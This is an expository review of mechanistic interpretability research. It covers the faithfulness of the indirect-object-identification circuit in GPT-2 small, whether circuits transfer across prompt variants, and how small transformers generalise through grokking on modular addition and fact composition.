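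A logit difference is easy to misread as an accuracy. If two names are the only options, a difference of d gives the right one a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−d)

which is about 0.89 for 2.118. Nainani and colleagues take this to mean that the model chooses the right name about 89% of the time, but it is not the share of prompts that the model gets right. If the difference were exactly 2.118 on every prompt, the model would prefer the right name on all of them. If it were 6 on half the prompts and −1.764 on the other half, the average would be the same and the model would be right only half the time. On Wang and colleagues' original prompts, the average of 3.56 converts to 0.97, while the actual share was 99.3%. Nor is 0.89 the chance that the model would write "Mary", since other words compete too. On those same original prompts, the right name's average probability was only 49%.

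### How the test helps the circuit

Nainani and colleagues trace the circuit's success to the way they tested it, and call the effect S2 Hacking. S2 is the second mention of the subject, the "John" just before "gave". On a DoubleIO prompt it works like this:

1. In the full model, both the second "Mary" and the second "John" are repeats. One of the S-inhibition heads, head 6 in layer 8, splits its attention between them.
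2. The signal to avoid John therefore competes with a signal to avoid Mary, which would explain why the model is less sure of its answer.
3. In the circuit, the only token with a route through the duplicate token and induction heads to the end of the prompt is the second "John". The researchers who found the circuit had left out the other routes because they had little effect on the original prompts.
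4. The averages that replace everything outside the circuit erase the information that Mary's name has also been repeated.
5. The S-inhibition head now attends mainly to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

The second mention of the subject is the wrong answer in all of these prompts, so a circuit that always suppresses it will do well however often Mary's name appears. The researcher has to mark that token before running the test, which gives away the answer, and the full model doesn't get that help.

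The attention patterns support this account. In the circuit, most heads attended to their usual tokens almost exactly as they do on ordinary prompts, with attention typically differing by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the full model, attention changed more in several heads, particularly the name movers.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that leaving discarded connections on can make a circuit look far too accurate, which is a reason to test circuits with those connections off. In S2 Hacking, however, turning them off had the same effect, because some of them carried the information that confuses the full model.

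### Circuits rediscovered on the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit on each set of prompts. Both new circuits contained every component of the original, plus extra connections from the added tokens. The DoubleIO circuit shared 92% of its connections with the original, and the TripleIO circuit shared 85%.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 small doesn't switch to a different set of heads when the second name repeats. The paper's conclusion that the circuit generalises surprisingly well is fair for the components, but the original circuit did not transfer, because its faithfulness on the new prompts was well above 1. It lacked only a few connections, but they were the ones that mattered for the model's loss of confidence. Edge overlap counts every connection equally, so it can be high even when two circuits behave very differently.

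The three-step algorithm doesn't explain the model's behaviour either, even though the model reuses the heads. When both names repeat, the full model still favours "Mary" on average, which a rule that discards every repeated name can't produce. Perhaps the heads add up several cues of different strengths instead of ruling names out. The formula for the S-inhibition signal is consistent with this, although Wang and colleagues derived it from prompts in which only one name repeats.

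The new prompts were also very close to the old ones, with a sentence or two about Mary added in the middle, so they don't test passive sentences or stories with a third person. Rai and colleagues varied IOI prompts more widely and found no pair of variants in GPT-2 small whose circuits transferred in both directions.

### Ordinary prompts on which the circuit fails

A circuit can also fail on the kind of prompt it came from. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the IOI prompts on which the circuit and GPT-2 small disagree most. They compared the two sets of predictions over the whole vocabulary, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

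D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the model's probability for token i and q_i is the circuit's. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, a divergence of D means the circuit gives that token a probability of e^−D.

Each measurement needed two prompts, one to complete and one to supply the values for the ablated parts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured a million pairs. When the two prompts shared a place and object, the average divergence was 0.59. If the full model were certain of a word, this divergence would mean that the circuit gave the word a probability of about 55%. The largest divergence was 8.83, which would mean a probability of about 0.015%.

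The prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob are having fun at a house, and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model's top prediction was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob", by a wide margin. In all ten of the worst cases that the paper lists, the circuit predicted the giver, while the model predicted the right person.

Many of these prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Sorting all the prompts by object gives this some support, since the circuit's worst results were especially bad for kisses and necklaces. But two of the ten prompts involve a basketball, and the dataset contains only eight objects. Rachel is the giver in four of the ten, so particular names may matter as well.

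Ten cases out of a million are enough to show that a circuit with a reasonable average can still make confident mistakes on ordinary sentences, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on a circuit for safety. They don't show that the circuit often chooses the wrong person, and only one pair in a thousand had a divergence above 3.85. Not every circuit fails this badly. When the same researchers tested a GPT-2 small circuit that completes a range of years with a later year, its worst divergence under the same conditions was 0.60.

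They also ran a harsher version in which the two prompts could differ in place and object. The average for IOI rose to 5.15, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6%, so the circuit did badly in general, not just in rare cases. In eight of the ten worst cases, its top word was "them". The prompt that supplied the ablated values describes one person giving something to two others, and "them" is a natural way to finish it, so the answer seems to have come partly from the wrong prompt.

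uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this version on the grounds that the IOI algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object. That is a fair challenge to the algorithm as a complete account of the model's behaviour. However, Wang and colleagues built the circuit to explain the choice between two names, while the divergence also penalises it for every other word it scores differently.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much the original 87% depends on the test's details. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score on ordinary IOI prompts was well over 100%. Scores fell when they took the replacement values from single prompts instead of an average. The circuit also scored higher when the giver came first in the opening clause ("John and Mary") than when the giver came second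 ("Mary and John"), although the two versions mean the same thing.

The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Those extremes mean little, because the ratio becomes very large when the model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. But even the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

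A faithfulness above 1 can therefore occur on ordinary prompts, so it isn't by itself a sign of S2 Hacking. The better evidence in Nainani and colleagues' results is the score's rise from 0.895 to 2.586 as Mary's name recurred, and the attention patterns that explain it.

### What later studies confirmed or revised

Later studies of GPT-2 small have largely confirmed which heads matter. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analyzed the task in terms of sparse autoencoder features instead of whole heads. Most of the important features came from heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, including two of the three name movers.

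The description of the position signal has changed more. Wang and colleagues expected it to reflect mainly the distance between the two mentions of the subject. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes that it depends instead on whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and". If so, the signal might fail in a sentence that introduces the two people without "and", even though a reader would find it just as easy to understand.

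The circuit is now so well known that an AI system that seems to discover it may be repeating published descriptions of it, which makes it a doubtful test for systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's heads and their roles, but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

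It is much less clear how far the findings extend beyond this model and task. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. Even GPT-2 small doesn't always reuse the same components across prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between them.

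## Does one task have one circuit or several?

Circuits that share almost no connections look like separate mechanisms. Separate mechanisms could explain some brittleness, because a model might have a reliable circuit for one wording of a question and a poor one for another. Three studies from 2026 examined whether a single task has a single circuit, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Franco, Rohr and colleagues reported in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that the IOI circuit changes with the order of the names or the wording of the sentence. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit from one version of a task often fails on another version. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that have different connections but perform the same computation.

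### Measuring overlap

A common measure of how much two circuits share is their Jaccard overlap, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have ten connections each and share six, they contain 14 different connections in total, so J is 6/14, or 0.43, even though each circuit shares 60% of its connections with the other. When two circuits are the same size and share a fraction s of their connections, J = s / (2 − s).

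A value of J is hard to interpret without baselines. Rai and colleagues keep the top 5% of a model's connections, and two random selections of that size would have a J of about 0.05/1.95, or 0.026. They also split the prompts for one version of a task into halves and searched for a circuit using each half. The two circuits had a J of only 0.58, meaning they shared about 73% of their connections. Roughly a quarter of a circuit can therefore change even when the kind of prompt stays the same.

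### IOI circuits traced one prompt at a time

Most automated searches average each connection's score over many prompts, which hides differences between prompts. Franco and colleagues developed ACC++, which traces a circuit from a single run on one prompt. It works backwards from the answer and looks for what made each attention head attend where it did.

For the current token d and an earlier token s, a head computes the score

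score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the two tokens' vectors and Ω is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. The head then converts its scores for all the earlier tokens into shares of attention. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions, so that

score(d, s) = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

u_k is a direction for the current token, v_k is its partner for the earlier token, and σ_k is the weight of the pair. Since x_d is the sum of what earlier components have written to the residual stream, the score splits into one term per component and direction. Franco and colleagues call one component's output along one direction a signal. ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention, then removes them one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's connections into that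 head. ACC++ then repeats this for the heads that produced those signals, but it can't trace back through an MLP layer.

Franco and colleagues used IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. If John is the giver, a giver-first prompt begins "When John and Mary" and a recipient-first prompt begins "When Mary and John". They traced the circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by Jaccard overlap.

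In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording within them. In Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, they formed more groups, which were small and based on wording. The kind of rewording that changes a circuit therefore depends on the model, even for two small models doing the same task.

The GPT-2 groups share many heads and signals, but one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, receives very different input in the two cases. In one giver-first prompt, Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives someone a basketball. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers' software labels "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and the name mover attends to "Kelly". That signal would pick the wrong person in a recipient-first prompt, where the second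 name is the giver's. In those prompts, the circuit relies on vaguer signals about parallel or repeated structure. This fits the earlier proposal that GPT-2 small tracks whether a name came before or after the word "and".

The descriptions are tentative. One language model wrote each description from examples of text that produced a strong signal, and another judged whether it fitted those examples better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description can pass without being accurate, because it only has to do better than chance. The difference in the name mover's input is more certain, because Franco and colleagues measured it directly from the signals.

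They also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing more than the others. Mostly the same components were active in each language, but some signals between them were specific to one language. The distance between circuits correlated strongly with the distance between their languages (0.88 for ancestry and 0.83 for syntax). But four languages give only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them, so the correlations are weak evidence.

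Franco and colleagues traced circuits only for correct answers, so these circuits can't explain wrong ones. GPT-2 small answered correctly with circuits from both groups, which, if anything, is evidence against the idea that switching circuits is harmful in itself.

### Running a circuit on another version of the task

Structural differences don't show whether a circuit from one group would work on prompts from the other. Rai and colleagues tested this on four tasks: IOI, entity binding (the lettered-boxes task), addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. They wrote 32 variants that differed in wording, complexity or the kind of name used. For each variant, they used a gradient-based search called EAP-IG to find a circuit on 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 others. They studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on the tasks it could do.

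Let f(C_i, D_j) be the faithfulness of the circuit from variant i on prompts from variant j. The shortfall of the borrowed circuit is

Δ(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

A transfer fails if this shortfall is larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts. The results for pairs of variants were:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
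| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways. The same circuit can also appear in several pairs. For example, 28 pairs in each of the two larger models come from eight circuits, one for each position in a list of eight boxes.

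Those positions produced the largest loss that Rai and colleagues highlight. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found using questions about the first box had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93 on them. (The paper's main text says the first-box circuit also scored 0.93 on its own prompts, but the appendix gives 0.80.) The first-box circuit scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on boxes two to seven, so the sharp drop came only at the eighth. The last box comes immediately before the question, so the model may be able to find it by a cue that doesn't work for the others.

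Replacing names with letters, as in "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person", gave the most consistent evidence of different circuits. Circuits failed to transfer between names and letters in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, transfer also failed when Rai and colleagues found the circuits by patching connections one at a time, a slower method that doesn't rely on gradients. GPT-2 small still answered 99.8% of the letter prompts correctly, so using a different circuit caused no visible loss of accuracy. The edit also repeats the word "Person" throughout the prompt, so it changes more than the characters' names.

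The study's closest test to ordinary paraphrasing showed almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received addition problems that asked for "the addition of" two numbers, for their "sum", or for "how much" one plus the other is. Every circuit scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on every phrasing. But the model got more than 99% of these problems right, so there was hardly any brittleness to explain.

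### What counts as a failed transfer

The shortfall can be large because the borrowed circuit is weak even on its own prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit from lists of three boxes scored only 0.41 on its own prompts. It did about as well or better on lists of other lengths, scoring between 0.40 and 0.82. But the other circuits did much better on their own prompts, so the three-box circuit's shortfall exceeds the noise threshold for all six of the other lengths. These shortfalls look more like failures of the original search than signs that the model handles three boxes differently.

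The distinction matters for name order in GPT-2 small. With the gradient-based search, the recipient-first circuit scored 0.59 on its own prompts and 0.52 on giver-first ones. That drop is small, but the transfer fails because the giver-first circuit scored 0.85 on the same giver-first prompts. The slower search gives clearer evidence of a real difference. The recipient-first circuit fell from 0.87 on its own prompts to 0.54 on giver-first ones, while the giver-first circuit scored 0.94 on its own prompts and 0.93 on recipient-first ones, so only the giver-first circuit works on both orders. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by contrast, the two circuits scored within 0.04 of each other on both kinds of prompt.

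The test also doesn't penalise scores that are too high. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit from lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two. This is far from matching the full model, but the test counts it as a successful transfer because the circuit from lists of two scored only 1.11. A circuit that outperforms the model because ablation has removed a source of confusion, which is called S2 Hacking, would pass in the same way.

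The noise threshold also accounts only for variation in the test prompts, not in the circuits themselves. Two searches on the same kind of prompt share only about 73% of their connections, so a fresh search could change the scores too. This matters most for narrow failures, such as the one pair of the seven that failed both ways because a shortfall of 5.9 percentage points exceeded the threshold of 5.3. The larger losses, such as the one for the eighth box, are much harder to attribute to noise.

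### One circuit that covers two mechanisms

A circuit that passes on every variant may still contain more than one mechanism. To show this, Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of two unrelated tasks. The faithfulness of the circuits from addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
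|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit was nearly useless on the other task's prompts, yet the mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit built for that task. The search had simply combined two mechanisms in the mixed circuit. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit.

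Averaging importance scores across tasks can combine separate circuits into one. Suppose a connection scores 4 on addition prompts and 0 on entity-binding prompts. Its average over an equal mixture is 2, so it still ranks above a connection that scores 1 on every prompt. The final circuit can therefore include the strongest connections for each task even though they never work together, and we can't detect this from its faithfulness score.

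All ten combinations of model and task pair showed this pattern with EAP-IG. A cruder gradient method reproduced it in seven of nine, and in one of the two exceptions the mixed circuit kept addition but largely lost entity binding. A highly faithful circuit can therefore contain several mechanisms, though a search won't always preserve them all.

Rai and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups before searching for circuits. Their method scores every connection separately for each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each group. In mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction, and in four of these pairs the new circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, it didn't consistently reveal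 more structure than a random split. The researchers also had to specify how many groups to make within a task, which nobody would know for an unfamiliar set of prompts.

### Different connections, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues made a much narrower change to the prompts. Their copying task has no meaning beyond its pattern. The model sees five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. The researchers varied whether the words were common or rare in the models' public training text, but kept the rule the same.

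They divided the words into four frequency bands and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, they ran three searches per condition with freshly sampled words, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

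The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare words were larger. On structure alone, the models seemed to have specialised circuits for rare and common words. Four further checks pointed the other way:

- Circuits transferred broadly. The connections that were specific to one band also helped on the other bands, which they shouldn't do if they performed a computation that only that band needed.
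- The connections shared by most bands formed a core. On its own, this core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.
- Swapping internal values between runs on different bands showed that the bands' representations were interchangeable.
- Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits that did the same job.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, they again found circuits that differed by word frequency but transferred broadly. A core shared by these circuits recovered nearly all of their accuracy.

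A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt; after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. The same search and transfer tests then found differences in both structure and function. This positive control shows that the method can detect a clear separation in a small model, though a subtle one in a larger model would be harder to find.

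The transfer test was sensitive enough to rule out large effects. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit on its own band. The study doesn't test for differences at the level of individual features or token positions. The smallest Pythia model is a poor test case because it solved only 30% to 67% of the copying problems.

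The result also depends on a strict test of each circuit. The circuit the researchers used to set the threshold for Pythia-1.4B keeps 2.6% of 80,581 connections, or about 2,100. The model has 408 attention heads and MLP layers, with about 200 outgoing connections each on average. The looser rule keeps all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, so a circuit with a single connection from every component would become the whole model. Almost any two circuits would look accurate under this rule, so it can't show which selected connections matter.

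### Why several circuits fit the same data

Redundancy inside a model is one reason for these results. Suppose heads A and B each raise the right answer's score by 3, and the rest of the model lowers it by 2. Either head alone is enough for the right answer to win. A search that tries removing A first will succeed and must then keep B, while a search that starts with B will keep A. The two circuits have zero overlap but give the same answers. Real models contain such redundancy, for example the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. A small change in the prompts can alter which of two redundant connections a search removes.

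Bayat Makou and colleagues describe experiments by Méloux and colleagues (2025) on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for researchers to check every possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that made no errors, more than one valid interpretation of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests in the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. Nobody can search a language model this exhaustively, but the Pythia results suggest that the same problem persists at up to 1.4 billion parameters.

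### How the three results fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears once the designs are side by side:

| Study | What changed in the prompts | What the researchers compared | Smallest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording, language | Structure and signals | One component's output along one direction |
| Rai and colleagues | Wording, complexity, kind of name, position | Structure and transfer | One connection between components |
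| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Structure, transfer and internal representations | One connection between components |

Some of the changes were much more likely than others to call for a different mechanism. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, but changing the order of two names can make a useful cue, such as "the second name", point to the wrong person. So it is unsurprising that word frequency produced no reliable difference in function while some of the other changes did.

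Results from Rai and colleagues show that overlap is also a poor guide to function. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three overlapped by only 0.36, yet they were equally faithful on both kinds of problem to two decimal places. In the same model, the circuits for the first and eighth boxes had a higher overlap, 0.45, but failed on each other's prompts. Across all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 for circuits that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred only one way. These results support Bayat Makou and colleagues' warning against inferring different mechanisms from structure alone.

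That warning applies to the groups that Franco and colleagues found. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco's team did not test whether circuits from one group work on the other. For name order in GPT-2 small, the transfer scores partly fill this gap. They suggest a real difference, but not two fully separate mechanisms, because the giver-first circuit also works on recipient-first prompts. No comparable test covers the wording groups in Pythia-160M, so the circuits for some of those groups could differ in structure but not in function.

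The choice of unit for comparing circuits can hide differences or exaggerate them. Comparing connections shows only whether one component affects another, so it could miss that the same two heads exchange different information on different prompts. Comparing signals can detect this. But Franco and colleagues count each direction separately when they group circuits, so if a head's output shifts from one direction to another, they treat the two versions as entirely different connections even when the effect is the same.

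The studies also differ in how they search for circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues rejected EAP-IG, the main method in Rai and colleagues' study, because it ranks connections independently and can return disconnected pieces. On the copying task, in Pythia models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG did much better in Rai and colleagues' tests, with a median faithfulness of 0.90 on the prompts used to find each circuit. Those tests measured the logit difference between chosen words, which is easier to recover than the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary.

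### Tests for a different mechanism

To show that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of prompt, researchers should first repeat the circuit search several times on each kind. The circuits must differ more between the two kinds than between searches on the same kind. Otherwise the difference could come from the search.

Each circuit should then be tested on the other's prompts with only its selected connections left on. Its score should be compared with its score on its own prompts as well as with the other circuit's score, because a circuit that does badly on the other's prompts may be weak in general rather than specialised. A score well above 1 should count as a mismatch. Agreement on individual prompts matters as well as the average. If the connections that the two circuits share are enough for both kinds of prompt, the remaining differences are poor evidence of separate mechanisms.

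A clear failure to transfer shows only that a circuit is insufficient on its own. To find out what the full model relies on, researchers can ablate the connections found only in the first circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If the two kinds of prompt rely on different mechanisms, this should reduce performance much more on the first kind than on the second, and ablating the connections found only in the second circuit should do the reverse. Backup components may compensate for the ablation, so a lack of harm wouldn't prove that the model doesn't normally use those connections. Researchers can check whether the tests are sensitive enough to find two mechanisms by running a positive control, a case where they already know that two exist.

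To show that switching between circuits makes a model brittle, researchers would also need to study its wrong answers. They would need pairs of questions where the model answers the original correctly but the reworded version incorrectly, and pairs where it answers both correctly. If a change of circuit causes the errors, it should be more common in the first group, and restoring the original circuit's signals should correct more answers than an equally large change elsewhere in the model.

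## Which learned mechanisms keep working beyond the training data?

A model that uses one circuit for every wording of a question can still fail on a new question, because the circuit may cover only cases that appeared in training. Some mechanisms store answers to particular questions, while others compute a rule that also gives the right answer to questions the model has never seen. The difference is easiest to study in small transformers trained by the researchers themselves, who therefore know every training example.

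### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This addition wraps around like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got the training sums right but still did badly on sums held out of training. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

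By then the network had learned a rule based on rotation around a circle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It combines two numbers using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113. For 100 + 50, the answer 37 scores 1 because 150 − 37 = 113, which corresponds to a whole number of turns around the circle.

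At a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the correct one, 37. At k = 14, the answer 45 scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which give high scores to different wrong answers. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5, while 45 would score about 1.4 and 38 about −2.

Ablations confirmed that the network relies on this rule. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also used the frequencies to track the rule during training, and found that it developed gradually while accuracy on the held-out sums was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, removed the memorised answers. The memorised answers and the rule both fit the training sums, as a shortcut and a sound rule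 often do, and here the penalty favoured the rule. Without a penalty of this kind, the network didn't grok.

All the held-out sums lie inside the training range. Each number appears in each position in about 34 training pairs, so only the combinations are new. The network has a separate learned vector for each number from 0 to 112 and no others, so its rule can't extend to new numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image-generating model that does modular addition on pictures. The method therefore isn't limited to transformers that read symbols, though it may be limited to modular addition.

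### Composition and comparison

Facts about people and places have no such regular structure, so a model has to store them one by one, but it can still learn a general rule for combining them. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts.

In their composition task, the model has to chain two facts. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should work out when Barack's wife was born, without writing down the intermediate step. The training data contained 40,000 single facts and a large sample of two-step questions. The model saw 5% of the facts only on their own, never as part of a two-step question.

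After 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of the training questions correctly. It answered at most 9.2% of new questions correctly when they combined the 95% of facts that were not set aside, but its accuracy on these questions approached 100% after about 50 times as much training. On questions that combined the 5% that were set aside, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

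In the comparison task, the model had to say, for example, whether one person was younger than, older than or the same age as another. This also requires two facts, and the researchers again kept some facts out of the training comparisons. This time the model learned to compare those facts.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to find out why. In composition, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the intermediate name, "Michelle". The upper layers must then look up her year of birth. But each layer runs only once, in order, so the model can't go back to the lower layers to find the second fact. The upper layers need their own copy of it, and training gives them copies only of facts that appeared as the second step of a training question, which the set-aside facts never did. On questions that used those facts, the model still found the right intermediate name,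 so the failure was in the second step.

In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both facts at the same time, and the upper layers compare the two values. The model stores all the facts in the same region, including those left out of the training comparisons, so the upper layers can use those too.

The training penalty on large parameters helps to explain both the success and the failure. Memorising every training answer in the composition task would mean storing about 314,000 facts. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each of the 40,000 single facts, or 80,000 in total, so the penalty should favour it. But nothing in training rewards storing a second copy of a fact that is never used as a second step. The model generalised sooner when there were more training questions per fact, because memorising the answers then required storing more facts. Adding data with the same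 number of questions per fact made no such difference.

The comparison circuit also worked on a harder test. Wang and colleagues left some people's values out of the training data and included only comparisons between these people and others whose values were given. The model then compared pairs of people with missing values and got 99.3% right, where guessing would score about 33%. It had inferred most of the missing values from the training comparisons.

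The two tasks differ not only in their circuits but also in their number of possible answers, which is three for a comparison and 2,000 for a two-step question, where any entity can be the answer. Changing the model gives better evidence that access to stored facts matters. When Wang and colleagues made the upper layers share parameters with the lower ones, accuracy improved on the set-aside facts in the composition task.

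### New facts in a trained circuit

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grokked model that has learned to chain two facts can do the same with a fact it has just learned. They trained a transformer whose layers share parameters until it could chain the set-aside facts, then taught it 2,000 new facts.

When a new fact came first in the chain, the model often found the intermediate name and completed the chain with an old fact straight away. When the new fact came second, the model still found the intermediate name but didn't complete the chain. Since the layers share parameters, a missing copy of the new fact in the upper layers can't fully explain this failure. A likely explanation is that the model learned each new fact with the name as an input token, and doesn't treat the vector it computes for that name partway through as equivalent to the token.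 He and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch in standard transformers.

They also found that a model can appear to grok without learning the two-step rule. In one run, they added training questions that used the set-aside facts in the second step but not the first. The model's accuracy on unseen questions eventually rose as it does in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not reveal the intermediate name. The lens can miss a name stored in an unusual form, but the model also failed to combine new facts with old ones, which supports the conclusion that it had learned something narrower.

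Long training wasn't essential either, provided training showed each fact in each role. When the added questions used the set-aside facts in both positions, the model formed the two-step circuit within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million for natural grokking. It performed the same as the grokked model on new facts.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two remedies. One is a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. This improves accuracy on unfamiliar combinations, but the model still makes some errors. The other is to train the model to write out the intermediate step, which Yao and colleagues had found raises accuracy to nearly 100%. The written name goes back into the model as an ordinary token, so the model can look up the second fact as it did the first. This may be one reason why reasoning models can follow chains of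 facts that a model answering immediately can't.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) distinguishes combining facts that never appeared together in training from following more reasoning steps than any training question required. A model that can combine two such facts may still be unable to follow a chain of five.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic from all kinds of text, and what they learn is less tidy than the rotation rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines four open models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama-3-8B has a single token for each number up to 1,000, and the researchers used only numbers and answers in that range.

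A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, MLP layers at that position produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to recover most of the model's performance.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder. No single neuron picks out 158, but together they can give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their software matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one recognisable pattern.

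As a simplified example of how such a system could go wrong, suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer from 140 to 160, and a third to every answer ending in 8. The right answer, 158, gets three points, while 148 and 168 get two each. If the second neuron fails to respond, 158 and 168 tie. If this account is right, wrong answers will often be close to the right one or share its last digit, and losing some of the neurons should lower accuracy without destroying it.

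Ablation supports the second prediction. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems that didn't fit it.

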